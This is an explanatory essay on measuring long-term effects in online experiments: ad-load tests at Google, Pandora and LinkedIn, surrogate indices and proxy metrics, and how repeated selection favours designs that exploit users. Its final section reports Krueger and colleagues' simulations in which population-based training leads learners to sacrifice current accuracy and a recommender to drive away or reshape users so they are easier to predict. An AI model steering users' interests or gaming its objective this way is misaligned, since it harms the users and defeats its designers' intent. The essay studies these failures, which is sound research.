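Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who runs experiments on his own website, argued in an online debate that if Google could make the 50% cut in ads and expect to earn more, then years of testing against short-run measures had led it to a design that was bad for users and for Google. Ads are Google's main business and among the things it tests most, he said, and he supposed that companies with less expertise do worse.

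A Google employee who worked on display ads, speaking in a personal capacity, replied that the company had studied ads blindness since at least 2007. Phones brought only about a tenth of its traffic in 2013, and similar experiments on desktop computers had come earlier. By the employee's account, better measurement let Google identify particular ads that earned money but led people to ignore the rest, and the launches did not correct a badly chosen number of ads. Gwern answered that a company with sound long-run testing would have found its ad load about right, not twice what it should have been.

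The 2011 auction change supports the employee's account of the timing, because it shows that Google was already using long-run measurements before the mobile experiments. But Google's researchers describe the mobile launches as a reduction in ad load, and halving the load is a large correction regardless of how the company chose which ads to drop. In a passage that Gwern quotes in *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*, they also admit that they used short-run satisfaction as a substitute before they could measure long-run effects. The evidence therefore suggests that Google had been showing too many ads on phones, but it does not show that Google neglected slow effects throughout its business, and it is not direct evidence about other companies.

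It is also unclear whether people used Google more after the cut. A 2022 blog post that shares the paper's title, *Focus on the Long-term*, lists lower retention among the harms of extra ads. But the paper, as Gwern quotes it, reports no statistically significant learned effect on the number of users or the number of tasks each brings to the search engine. Gwern tries to estimate the change in usage from revenue. Half as many ads, each clicked about 18% more often, would bring in 59% of the old revenue, so he estimates that searches must have risen by 50% to 70% to make up the difference. However, he combines an 18% increase from one launch with a 50% cut made over several. He also assumes that the price per click stayed the same and that the ads Google removed were as valuable as those it kept, which is unlikely if Google removed the worst ones.

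### Pandora and LinkedIn

The music service Pandora ran the clearest test of how people's use of a service responds to advertising over time. It randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine groups with different numbers of audio ads and kept them there for 21 months (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*). The experiment ran from June 2014 to April 2016, according to its registry entry (Reiley, 2018, *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Advertising*). Reiley filed the entry two years after the experiment ended, so it does not show that the researchers chose their outcomes in advance.

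Gwern reproduces results from an earlier version of the paper. The control group heard about 3.6 ads an hour. The group with the fewest ads heard 2.7 and by the end was listening 1.7% more than the control group, while the group with the most heard 5.0 and was listening 2.8% less. Each additional ad per hour reduced listening time by about 2.1%. Most of that decline came from people coming back less over months. About 41% of it came from people who had stopped using Pandora altogether, and another 41% from people who listened on fewer days. Only 18% came from shorter listening on the days people used it.

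A month-long experiment would have found only a third of this sensitivity to ads. Gwern estimates by extrapolation that Pandora's normal ad load reduced total listening by 7.5%. That may be right, but no group heard fewer than 2.7 ads an hour, so the estimate depends on the relationship between ads and listening staying linear down to zero ads.

A second Pandora experiment varied the number of ads served to more than seven million users over 18 months. According to *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, the effect on listening took more than a year to stabilize, while the effect on paid subscriptions took less than six months. More ads drive some listeners to buy the ad-free version and others to leave. A company that judged a heavier ad load after six months would therefore see nearly all of the gain in subscribers but only part of the loss in listening.

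LinkedIn found much less learning in its news feed. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) varied the minimum gap between two ads from three items to nine, against a normal gap of six. They adapted Google's cookie-cookie-day design to logged-in members. For each gap, about a million members had that gap all the time. In a pool of about 50 million others, the software applied it with a probability of 0.42%, or about one time in 240, and otherwise used the normal gap. The paper's measure of learning is

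(click rate with constant exposure − click rate with rare exposure) / click rate with rare exposure

After three months, the learned change was negative for members who saw ads more densely than usual and positive for those who saw them less densely, as ad blindness and sightedness predict. But it was much smaller than the immediate change. Total activity in the feed showed no measurable learning. Daily users account for most of that activity, and they had adjusted early. The number of different people who interacted with the feed did drift, probably because occasional visitors reacted slowly.

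The two services' results may differ because listeners cannot skip an audio ad, because people need LinkedIn for work, or because LinkedIn had only three months of data. Yan and colleagues note that most of the long-term effects were still changing when they wrote.

### Did Facebook users without ads value it more?

Facebook has kept a random group of users almost free of ads since 2013. It assigns people to the group when they open an account. In 2022 the group contained 0.5% of Facebook's 2.9 billion users, or about 14.5 million people. The company says it maintains the group to check that its systems work properly. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues used the group to study whether ads make Facebook less valuable to its users.

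The researchers surveyed 53,166 users in 13 countries, about a quarter of them from the group without ads. They asked each person whether they would give up Facebook for a month in exchange for a sum equivalent to $5 to $100. Each answer had a 2% chance of becoming a real offer, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. The researchers used the pattern of acceptances to estimate the median price at which users would give up Facebook.

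The median value users placed on Facebook was $31.95 a month for those without ads and $31.04 for those with them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from $1.25 less to $3.06 more for users without ads, so they did not value Facebook measurably more. The study could reliably have detected a difference of $3.18, about 10% of the median, but might have missed a smaller one.

However, users with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook in the week before the survey. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that ads may draw people's attention away from the platform, and conclude that time spent is a poor measure of how ads affect welfare. If so, an A/B test on time spent would have recorded a sizeable loss even though the survey found no clear change in value.

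The survey's sample is biased in favour of ads. The researchers invited people through the Facebook feed and weighted the answers to represent monthly active users. The survey therefore missed anyone whom ads had driven away, and the people who remained in the group with ads may have been those who minded them least. Four of the seven authors worked at Meta and held a financial interest in it, and a fifth had worked there during the research. The study compared normal advertising only with almost none, so it does not show how users would react to twice as many ads.

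### What goes wrong in long measurements

A website that identifies users by cookies loses track of them over time. Microsoft points out that people who clear their cookies can land in the other arm of the experiment on their next visit. If 20% of the people in each arm had spent the earlier months in the other arm, a learned difference of 1 point would appear as 0.6 points, because each arm would include people with habits learned in the other. People who never clear their cookies may also be unusual. Google's researchers respond that ad quality predicted the learning they measured, which would be unlikely if cookie loss had produced it. Pandora, LinkedIn and Facebook avoid most of the problem because their users log in.

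Users who quit cause a different error. Suppose each arm has 100 users who together click 1,000 ads a month. In the treatment arm, 20 people who clicked only five each get annoyed and leave. The other 80 behave exactly as before, but their average is now 11.25 clicks instead of 10. Comparing averages among active users would therefore show a 12.5% increase, even though total clicks have fallen by 10%. Comparing totals for everyone originally assigned to each arm would reveal the loss.

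Simionato and colleagues, writing mainly from Huawei, propose a measure that includes the people who left. For a user u it adds up the metric m over all future days, multiplied by a variable S that is 1 while the user is still active and 0 after that:

expected remaining lifetime value = E[ Σₜ m_u(t) × S_u(t) ]

They tested it by simulating a streaming service that inserts ads between videos. They started with 14 days of real click data on 41,768 users and added an effect that faded and a tendency to quit. The click metric rose by 0.32 in the first week, and the estimated long-run effect on active users was close to zero, at 0.02, but remaining lifetime value fell by 0.70. A company that looked only at the first two figures could have launched the ads.

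The same paper improves on Google's cookie-cookie-day estimator by using every group of users that enters the test, regardless of when they join, and giving more weight to the more precise comparisons. In 100 simulations, this halved the width of the confidence intervals. The average error in the predicted long-run effect fell less, from 0.15 to 0.13. These simulations are an easy test because their data follow the same kind of exponential curve that the method assumes. A real trend might depart from that curve after day 14, and reweighting data from the first two weeks would not reveal the change.

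Spillover between arms is harder to correct. If users in one arm share fewer links because they see more ads, their friends in the other arm also have less to read, and the comparison misses part of the damage. Gwern captured the effect of sharing between readers by switching banner ads on and off for his entire website in random two-day blocks over 288 days in 2017 and comparing total traffic. He estimated that showing ads to all readers would reduce traffic by 14%. But this design misses slow effects, because the same regular readers visit in both kinds of block, and any aversion they build up over months lowers traffic on days with and without ads. Hohnhold and colleagues acknowledge that tests on users also cannot show how advertisers respond.

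Long measurements also leave some of the people in them worse off. If a launched feature is good, the holdout group goes without it for months or years, and engineers must maintain the old version. If the feature exploits users, the holdout group is better off without it, and the company loses revenue. Some Pandora listeners, chosen at random, heard nearly twice as many ads as others for 21 months.

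Companies therefore run few long tests. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) proposes predicting a new test's long-term effect from its early data and a large store of completed experiments. It treats each experiment's path over time as one draw from a wider population of such paths. This helps only if the stored experiments resemble the new test. Sigerson and colleagues report that teams usually stop tests early when the effects are very large, whether good or bad, so companies have few long records of the changes that affected users most.

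## How is a short test judged by a distant outcome?

Companies run few long tests, so they usually have to predict a change's long-run effect from a short one. A common tool is the surrogate index, a prediction of a long-run outcome from several short-run measures. Google's model of ads blindness was a simple example. The general method comes from *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025), which economists and technology companies had been using in draft since 2019.

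### Building the index

Suppose a video app wants to know how a new feature affects retention after six months, but can test it for only two weeks. It starts with past users whose six-month result it already knows. For each of them it has short-run measures S, such as active days in a given fortnight, and traits X from before that fortnight, such as country and account age. It also has the long-run outcome Y, which is 1 if the user was still active six months later and 0 otherwise. From these records the company estimates

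μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

which is the expected long-run outcome for a user with short-run measures s and traits x. This function is the surrogate index. The company then runs its two-week test, calculates μ for every user in both arms, and subtracts the control arm's average from the treatment arm's.

If the relationship is linear, the predicted long-term effect is a weighted sum of the short-term effects. Suppose that in past data, each extra active day is associated with six-month retention 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra comment with retention 0.2 points higher. A feature that adds 0.4 active days and 0.5 comments per user then has a predicted effect of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3 points. The weights come from past data, so managers don't have to argue about how many comments an active day is worth.

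### What has to be true

The predicted effect equals the true average effect if three assumptions hold. In the table, W is the user's arm, and P is the data set the user belongs to, either the new experiment (E) or the older records (O). The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the vertical bar means "given".

| Assumption | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | Among users with the same traits, the arm is unrelated to how a user would respond | W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) \| X, P = E |
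| Surrogacy | Once S and X are known, the arm gives no further information about Y | W ⊥ Y \| S, X, P = E |
| Comparability | Users with the same S and X have the same long-run outcomes in the test as in the old records | P ⊥ Y \| S, X |

Random assignment satisfies the first assumption. *Many Hands Make Light Work* points out that the other two both require the relation between short-run and long-run outcomes to stay fixed. Surrogacy requires it to be the same in both arms, and comparability requires it to be the same in old and new data. A company can't check this when it needs the answer, because its test contains W without Y and its old records contain Y without W. Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions together have no testable implications in this situation.

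Their example of a failure is a clickbait ad. People who click on informative ads often go on to buy, but clickbait gets clicks from people with no interest in the product. An index based on clicks and built from data on informative ads would therefore predict sales that never happen. Adding time spent on the seller's website should reduce the error, which is one reason to combine several short-run measures.

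Surrogacy can fail even when a design affects Y only through S. Chen (2026) gives a two-line example in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*: S = T + U and Y = S + U. Let T be 1 for users who get the design, and let U be an unrecorded factor, such as free time, that makes people more active now and more likely to stay. In old data without the design, S equals U, so Y is twice S and the index predicts two units of retention per active day, but a design that adds one active day adds only one unit.

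Sigerson and colleagues report that workshop participants expected this bias on most platforms, and that some doubted a media company could ever remove it. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), the bias can produce a "surrogate paradox", in which short-run engagement rises while long-run retention falls. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the index meant to handle such hidden causes.

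### Nine years of employment from eighteen months

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. In Riverside County, researchers randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and followed both groups for 36 quarters, or nine years. The programme raised the average employment rate over those years by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2.

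Athey and colleagues tested whether they could have known this earlier by setting aside the long-run results for Riverside. They built the index from 13,725 people in three other counties, ignoring who had received training there. The short-run measures were employment, earnings and welfare receipt. The table compares the index with the simpler method of assuming that the average effect so far will last. Standard errors are in brackets.

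| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 (1.3) | 1.1 (0.3) |
| 3 | 10.4 (1.1) | 4.2 (0.4) |
| 6 | 11.7 (1.0) | 6.1 (0.6) |
| 12 | 10.8 (1.0) | 6.5 (0.7) |
| 24 | 8.5 (1.0) | 6.4 (0.9) |

Riverside pushed people to take any job they could find, so the effect was large at first and then faded. The simple method missed the fading, but the index was built on data from the other counties about how long early employment tends to last. With six quarters of data, it came within 0.3 points of the nine-year measurement, with half the standard error.

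The first row is a warning for anyone running two-week tests. With one quarter of data, the index predicted 1.1 points with a very small standard error but was wrong by a factor of six. Six quarters cover a sixth of the period Athey and colleagues wanted to predict, whereas two weeks cover only about a thirteenth of six months.

The full data also allowed a direct test of the assumptions. Surrogacy held well at six quarters, since training had almost no remaining effect on employment after controlling for S and X. Comparability failed, because people in Riverside worked slightly less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same early record. The index still worked because a uniform difference between places affects both arms equally and cancels out. Most of its precision comes from assuming surrogacy, since without that assumption the six-quarter data would be compatible with any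 effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

### Netflix's 200 tests

In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues compared predictions from 14 days of Netflix data with effects measured over 63 days. They used 1,098 arms from tests of personalization algorithms. Their index was an autosurrogate, which predicted a metric only from its own earlier values. They fitted its weights either to the same users' behaviour before the test or to data from a similar test.

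The 95% agreement reported earlier is the share of arms for which the index and the 63-day measurement gave the same statistical conclusion. If Netflix had launched every arm with a significant gain on the index, 79% of those launches would also have shown a significant gain at 63 days. The launches would have included 65% of all the arms with a significant gain at 63 days, and none that turned out to be significantly harmful.

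The 95% agreement is less impressive than it looks because about 79% of the 63-day results were not significant in either direction, so calling every arm neutral would have agreed 79% of the time. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. If 79% of the long results and 86.5% of the short ones were not significant, agreement can't have exceeded 92.5%. The 63-day average also includes the first 14 days, so the index already included data from 22% of the period it was predicting.

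Even so, the results give companies a reason to rely on short tests. Short tests found 65% of the winners, so Netflix would need about 53% more tests to make the same gains, but a two-week cycle could allow up to four times as many. This calculation assumes that the effects of separate changes can be added together and that extra ideas are as good as the existing ones.

Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop found it hard to beat autosurrogates, which are short-term measurements of the long-term outcome itself. They knew of exceptions, such as travel bookings, which are too rare to show up in a short test. They also distrusted indices that nobody could explain.

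### Choosing proxies from past experiments

A company with many completed tests can learn directly which short-run measures move together with its north-star metric. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, did this with 307 tests of a recommendation system at Google. They define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect in a test and the true long-run effect:

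quality = corr(Δᴺ, Δᴾ) / √(1 + Ξ / Var(Δᴾ))

Here Δᴺ and Δᴾ are a change's true effects on the north star and the proxy, and Ξ is the variance of the chance error in the proxy's measured effect. A good proxy therefore has to track the north star and be measured precisely. Ξ shrinks as a test grows, so precision matters more in small tests, and in large tests a noisier proxy can be better if it tracks the north star more closely.

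Chance differences between the arms of a test can distort the estimated correlation between short-run and long-run effects. If one arm happens to get more active users, its short-run and long-run results both look better. Sigerson and colleagues note that even fake experiments, made by shuffling users at random, show strong relationships between metrics for this reason. Tripuraneni and colleagues use a statistical model to separate the true effects from this shared noise.

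The best combination of three metrics had a quality of 0.30 on tests held back for evaluation, compared with 0.28 for an earlier method and 0.26 for the best single metric. If effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, a proxy with quality ρ matches the direction of the long-run effect with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is about 60% for a quality of 0.30. Many of the errors matter little because the effects are close to zero, but selection is still much noisier than it looks when a dashboard shows only a single number.

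Netflix has also used past experiments to choose its measures. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) compares launch rules by how much each would have raised the north-star metric in total across 123 past tests. A new proxy did better than the old one. Netflix adopted it and had computed it for 257 tests by the time of the paper. *PROXIMA* (2026) instead audits a proxy that a company already uses and looks for groups of users for whom the proxy fails.

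Sometimes a company can measure the north star during the test, but only with a lot of noise. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) takes a weighted average of the measured effects on the proxy and the north star, with more weight on the north star in larger tests. In 15 Netflix tests, the proxy was clicks and the north star was plays. The best blend used clicks alone below about two million users per arm, and gave clicks 52% of the weight at five million and 10% at 25 million.

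### A design that the index gets wrong

The index described earlier values each active day at 0.5 points of six-month retention. A team tests a design that sends users repeated reminders, and it adds two active days per user in two weeks. The predicted gain is 2 × 0.5 = 1 point. But the reminders also annoy people, which lowers retention by 1.5 points over the following months, and no measure in the index captures that annoyance. The true effect is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 points. If 40% of users would otherwise have stayed, the company expects 41% to stay, but only 39.5% do.

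The error isn't visible in the test results. If active days have a standard deviation of four across users, the predicted gain from a test with a million users in each arm is between 0.99 and 1.01 points. The interval is narrow because the index omits everything about retention that active days don't explain, including the annoyance.

Facebook has measured a reversal of this type. According to Sigerson and colleagues, it removed several quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users. The most important were those against clickbait and pages built to show ads. After one month the group was more active by most metrics and was shown about 0.4% more posts. After two years it was less active than other users. An index based on the first month's activity would have shown a gain.

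### Why repeated selection finds the gaps

Write a design's predicted effect as I = Y + G, where Y is now its true effect on retention and G is the gap between prediction and truth. Suppose that Y and G are unrelated and follow bell curves centred on zero. Among designs with the same predicted effect I, the average gap is

E[G | I] = [σ_G² / (σ_Y² + σ_G²)] × I

where σ_Y and σ_G are the standard deviations of the true effects and the gaps. If the two are equal, half of every predicted gain is gap. This is the arithmetic of the winner's curse, with one important difference. Larger samples shrink chance error, but G is a real property of the design and comes out the same in every repetition of the test.

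In this simple case the launches still raise retention, but by less than predicted. They lower it on average only if designs with large gaps tend to do harm, strongly enough that the covariance of G and Y is below −σ_Y². The nagging design fits this pattern, with a gap of +1.5 and a true effect of −0.5.

Larger tests can lead to more mistaken launches, because they detect even small movements in the proxy that have nothing to do with the north star. Chou simulated changes with no effect on the north star and launched them whenever an imperfect proxy rose significantly. The share launched grew with the size of the test.

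Engineers also learn from what wins. Suppose that 10 of every 100 proposals are nags, that 40% of nags pass because reminders reliably add active days, and that 5% of other ideas pass. Then 4 nags and 4.5 other ideas launch, so nags make up 47% of the winners. If the next 100 proposals have the same mix as these winners, nags make up 88% of the next winners. Real teams don't copy past winners this closely, but any tendency to do so leads them to propose more of the changes that the test wrongly favors. A participant in the workshop of Sigerson and colleagues gave a possible example, in which a team finds that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60 and starts sending a notification every seven days.

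### What corrects an index

A long holdout measures the error directly. After six months, retention is 39.5% among users with reminders and 40% in the holdout, so the predicted gain of one point was 1.5 points too high.

Re-estimating the index from ordinary records may not help. If the annoyance lowers every user's retention by 1.5 points regardless of activity, then among nagged users an extra active day still goes with 0.5 points more retention. The new index has a lower baseline but the same weight on active days, so it predicts another one-point gain from the next nagging design.

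The company has to use the long-run effects of experiments instead. Suppose ten old tests each added two active days. Nine raised retention by one point, and the tenth, the nagging design, lowered it by half a point. The average effect is 0.85 points, so the best single weight falls from 0.5 to 0.425 per active day, and the nagging design still scores +0.85. The index ranks it correctly only if the company adds a measure that distinguishes it from the others, such as the share of users who switch notifications off. If the nagging design raised this share by 3 points and the other designs left it unchanged, weights of 0.5 per active day and −0.5 per point would give the nagging design its correct score of −0.5.

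Sigerson and colleagues note that a company needs at least as many long experiments as the index has measures, and that most companies have too few. An index learned from notification tests may also mislead a team that applies it to ranking tests.

When some users' long-run outcomes have already arrived, a method called prediction-powered inference can correct the index within the same test. In the version that Chen recommends, the estimate is

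(effect on Y among users with known outcomes) + λ × (effect on predictions among all users − effect on predictions among users with known outcomes)

where λ sets how much weight the predictions get. The index's errors largely cancel in the second bracket, so a bad index makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. This works only if the users with known outcomes are a random sample. The earliest people to join a test may not be, for example if the test began during a holiday.

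Comparing this estimate with the index's own can reveal a failure, but often doesn't. Using data from an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, Chen found that the index was off by about 25% and that its 95% confidence intervals contained the right answer only 7% of the time. The comparison detected the failure in just 11% of random splits of the data, but it did detect the index's failure in an advertising experiment with 14 million users. Large platforms can therefore catch errors that smaller companies would miss, if they wait for the outcomes.

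Holdouts are limited by how long they take. A platform that runs 10,000 tests a year makes about 5,000 launch decisions before its first six-month result comes back. A holdout judged by retention also corrects only errors about retention. If a design makes people miserable but keeps them on the app, the index's prediction of retention is accurate, so the holdout shows no error.

### The index as a value function

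Reinforcement learning has a close equivalent of the surrogate index, called a value function. It gives the expected sum of future rewards from a given state:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | the current state is s]

An algorithm that has learned V can look only one step ahead and still pursue distant rewards. It picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state. A testing programme with a surrogate index works in much the same way. The state is the user's measures S and traits X after two weeks, the long-run outcome Y replaces the later rewards, and the test is the single step. The company launches the arm with the higher average μ(S, X).

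The assumptions also correspond. Value functions rely on the Markov property, under which the current state contains everything from the past that matters for the future. Surrogacy is the same condition applied to S and X. In the nagging example, the index leaves out annoyance, which is part of the state.

A two-week test can therefore select for results that appear months later, even if every model in the product learns only from the next click. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) provides direct evidence from rules that decide which customers get a treatment. Rules learned from one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat existing practice. Rules learned from an index of 18-month revenue did better, and after the first month the index gave estimates of the average effect that were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. These rules also performed similarly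 to rules learned from actual 18-month revenue, although Sigerson and colleagues caution that this comparison had low statistical power.

The parallel weakens once a change launches. A value function describes what follows if the system keeps acting as it did when the data were collected, and an index learned from old records describes the old product. But a launched reminder keeps arriving in later months. Sigerson and colleagues point out that any permanent change violates the classical surrogacy assumption for this reason. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) handles lasting treatments by chaining predictions from one interval to the next, much as some reinforcement learning algorithms build long-range values from short-range ones.

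Reinforcement learning also has a theorem that choosing actions by the old value function improves the system if the new choice looks at least as good in every state. An A/B test checks only the average over users' current states, and months of reminders may move users into other states.

A value function can also score every state a user passes through and so guide each action, while a launch decision uses one average per arm. That difference disappears if engineers, or the AI agents that now write new reward functions, use the index as the reward for training a ranking model. Otherwise, the index can favour a slow way of exploiting users only after some version of that exploitation has appeared in a test.

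## Can selection find what no learner was trained to seek?

A surrogate index is a deliberate way to make a testing programme optimize for long-term outcomes. Repeated selection can have the same effect unintentionally, even when every learner is trained only on immediate results. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran three simulations to show this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They added a procedure that repeatedly copied the best-performing learners, then checked whether the learners began to change their surroundings in ways that made later rounds easier.

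### Making users easier to predict

Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm's outputs change its own future inputs, such as its users' interests. The work began as a 2019 workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, which Krueger, Maharaj and Leike wrote with Shane Legg. That year, a University of Cambridge reading group announced its session on the paper with the example of a program that predicts when someone will want coffee. The program learns that the person drinks it in the morning and starts waking them when they try to sleep in.

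A news feed could do something similar. Suppose half its visitors are football fans and half have varied tastes. Its ranking model predicts the fans' clicks correctly 90% of the time and the other group's clicks 50% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 70%. If the feed drives the second group away, accuracy rises to 90%, although the model predicts nobody's clicks any better. The feed could also raise the model's accuracy by narrowing the second group's tastes.

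Not every such shift is bad. Krueger and colleagues mention a collision-warning system, which makes its own predictions false by helping drivers avoid collisions. The news feed is a problem because its designers wanted better predictions of the interests people already had, but the accuracy score also improves when the feed changes those interests to make them easier to predict.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish three ways an incentive can relate to a learner. An incentive is *present*, as in Carroll and colleagues' definition, if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. It is *pursued* if the learner behaves that way. In the news feed, an incentive to drive people away is present whenever some users are harder to predict than others. A myopic learner is not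 rewarded for who visits tomorrow, so the incentive is not revealed to it. A procedure that compares whole learners over time may reveal the incentive, but the learners may not pursue it, for example because it is too hard to work out which articles drive people away.

The behaviour can still happen by accident when the incentive for it is hidden. Hiding the incentive also does not reward the learner for keeping users as they are. Krueger and colleagues consider that an advantage, because people's preferences should be free to change in response to good arguments and evidence.

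### Copying the best learners

The selection procedure in the paper is population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the task. After a set number of training steps, called the interval, it does the following:

1. It measures how well each learner is performing.
2. It overwrites the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20%.
3. It makes small random changes to every learner's settings, such as how fast it learns.

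Training then resumes until the end of the next interval. Training is the inner loop and copying is the outer loop. The copies include the learner's weights as well as its settings. Krueger and colleagues point out that this gives the outer loop more control than most automatic tuning methods, which choose only the settings.

*Non-myopia stories*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, illustrates the idea with 100 programs that collect stamps. Gradient descent, the inner loop, updates each program every 10 days. Every 50 days, an outer loop replaces the 50 worst collectors with copies of the 50 best. A program that gives up stamps in its first ten days to collect many more in its fifth week would score badly in the inner loop but well in the outer loop.

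### A prediction task with a shortcut

A learner may fail to pursue an incentive simply because it is too weak. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests", tasks so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. A learner passes if it ignores the opportunity to influence future rounds.

In the supervised test, the learner predicts two random numbers in every round. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each in the current round is always 0. The second number always has variance 1. The first normally has variance σ², but it is zero if the learner's previous prediction for the second number was above 0.5. The score is the squared error.

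Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.5² = 0.25 to the expected squared error. In the next round, it removes the whole error on the first number, which is σ². This lowers the total error over the two rounds whenever σ² is greater than 0.25, but the reduction comes a round too late to affect training, so training pushes the prediction back towards zero.

Learners trained without an outer loop passed this test. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training with large populations, the learners often failed, giving up accuracy in the current round to make the next one easier. This happened even though the outer loop selected on the same error that the inner loop was reducing, measured on the last step of each interval.

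### A prisoner's dilemma against oneself

The other unit test is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. The rewards are as follows.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | +1/2 | 0 |

Whatever happened last round, defecting raises the current round's reward by half a point and lowers the next round's by a full point. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per round, and one that always defects gets −1/2. The discount factor γ is 0, so a myopic learner should defect. The test checks whether the learner is myopic, so defecting counts as passing even though it earns less overall.

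Each learner consists of a single number that sets its probability of defecting. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusts that number to make well-rewarded moves more likely. REINFORCE alone passed the test, as the learners almost never ended up cooperating. With population-based training added, they often did. Cooperation was more common with larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for the outer loop to copy, and with shorter intervals, which give the outer loop more chances to act. In Krueger and colleagues' runs with 10, 100 and 1,000 learners, cooperation emerged only when the population was large enough and the interval short enough.

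### How selection favoured cooperation

One explanation is that the outer loop works on a longer time scale. Over several rounds, a learner's last reward depends partly on its own earlier moves, so a habit of cooperating improves its score. To isolate this effect, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximize the total reward over the last T rounds. This also produced cooperation, but only when T was greater than 1.

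Population-based training produced cooperation even at an interval of 1, when the outer loop scores a single round, so a longer time scale can't explain that result. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop also exploits a correlation between a learner's current policy and the state it is in. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it tends to be in the state with the better rewards.

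In an example from the paper's appendix, five learners have been cooperating. There is no inner training, and the outer loop copies the best learner over the worst after every round. Then learner 1 starts to defect. The table below shows the first two rounds, which Krueger and colleagues describe, and later rounds worked out by the same rules.

| Round | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3 to 5 | Copy made after the round |
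|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, +1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | 1 over 2 |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, +1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | 2 over 1 |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | 3 over 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | 3 over 1 |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | 3 over 2 |
| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | 3 over 2 |
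| 7 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | |

Defection brings a gain for one round in each environment, enough to spread it to one neighbour. Both defectors then face the results of their own previous moves and fall behind the cooperators. The outer loop never adds up rewards over time, but it still removes the short-sighted policy.

Krueger and colleagues tested the correlation by itself in a control run without an outer loop. They again set γ to 0 and used Q-learning, which here keeps an average of the rewards from each move and usually makes the move with the higher average. If both states were equally common, the average would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, so the learner would defect. But a learner that tends to repeat itself mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects after defecting, for −1/2. By these averages, cooperation can then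 look as good as defection.

In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learner ended up cooperating most of the time. In those runs the two averages stayed close together, at around −0.07. When the average for defecting rose, the learner defected repeatedly, and the resulting penalties brought the average down again. However, this result required giving the learner an invented memory of having defected twice in a row for −1/2, and having it play the first round as if it had just cooperated. Without such a start, the Q-learner always learned to defect.

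In the discussion of *Non-myopia stories*, one commenter wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had shown non-myopic behaviour without an outer loop, and another replied with this Q-learner. The Q-learner is a valid counterexample and shows that setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but its special start makes it much weaker evidence than the runs with selection.

### A simulated news feed

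The third experiment moves from abstract games to a simple model of a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top of the page, and the user clicks an article according to their interests. The recommender is a small neural network trained only to predict which article the user will click.

Showing an article changes the user type x that saw it in two ways. If g is the type's loyalty, W its interest in each type of article and ŷ the article at the top, the updates are

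g(x) ← g(x) + α₁ W(x, ŷ)

W(x, ŷ) ← W(x, ŷ) + α₂

after which the simulation rescales the interests of that user type. Loyalty rises if users like the top article and falls if they don't, and types with higher loyalty visit more often. Interest in the top article always rises, which imitates the finding that people are more likely to believe a story they have seen before. The rates were α₁ = 0.03 and α₂ = 0.003.

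Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials, each with 20 recommenders that began with identical populations of users in separate copies of the site. Every 10 steps, the outer loop selected on accuracy and copied recommenders, four at a time, without changing their settings. For comparison, they ran the same trials without copying, using the same random seeds.

With the outer loop, accuracy improved faster, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests drifted further in total. After a few hundred steps, a single user type typically made up almost the whole audience.

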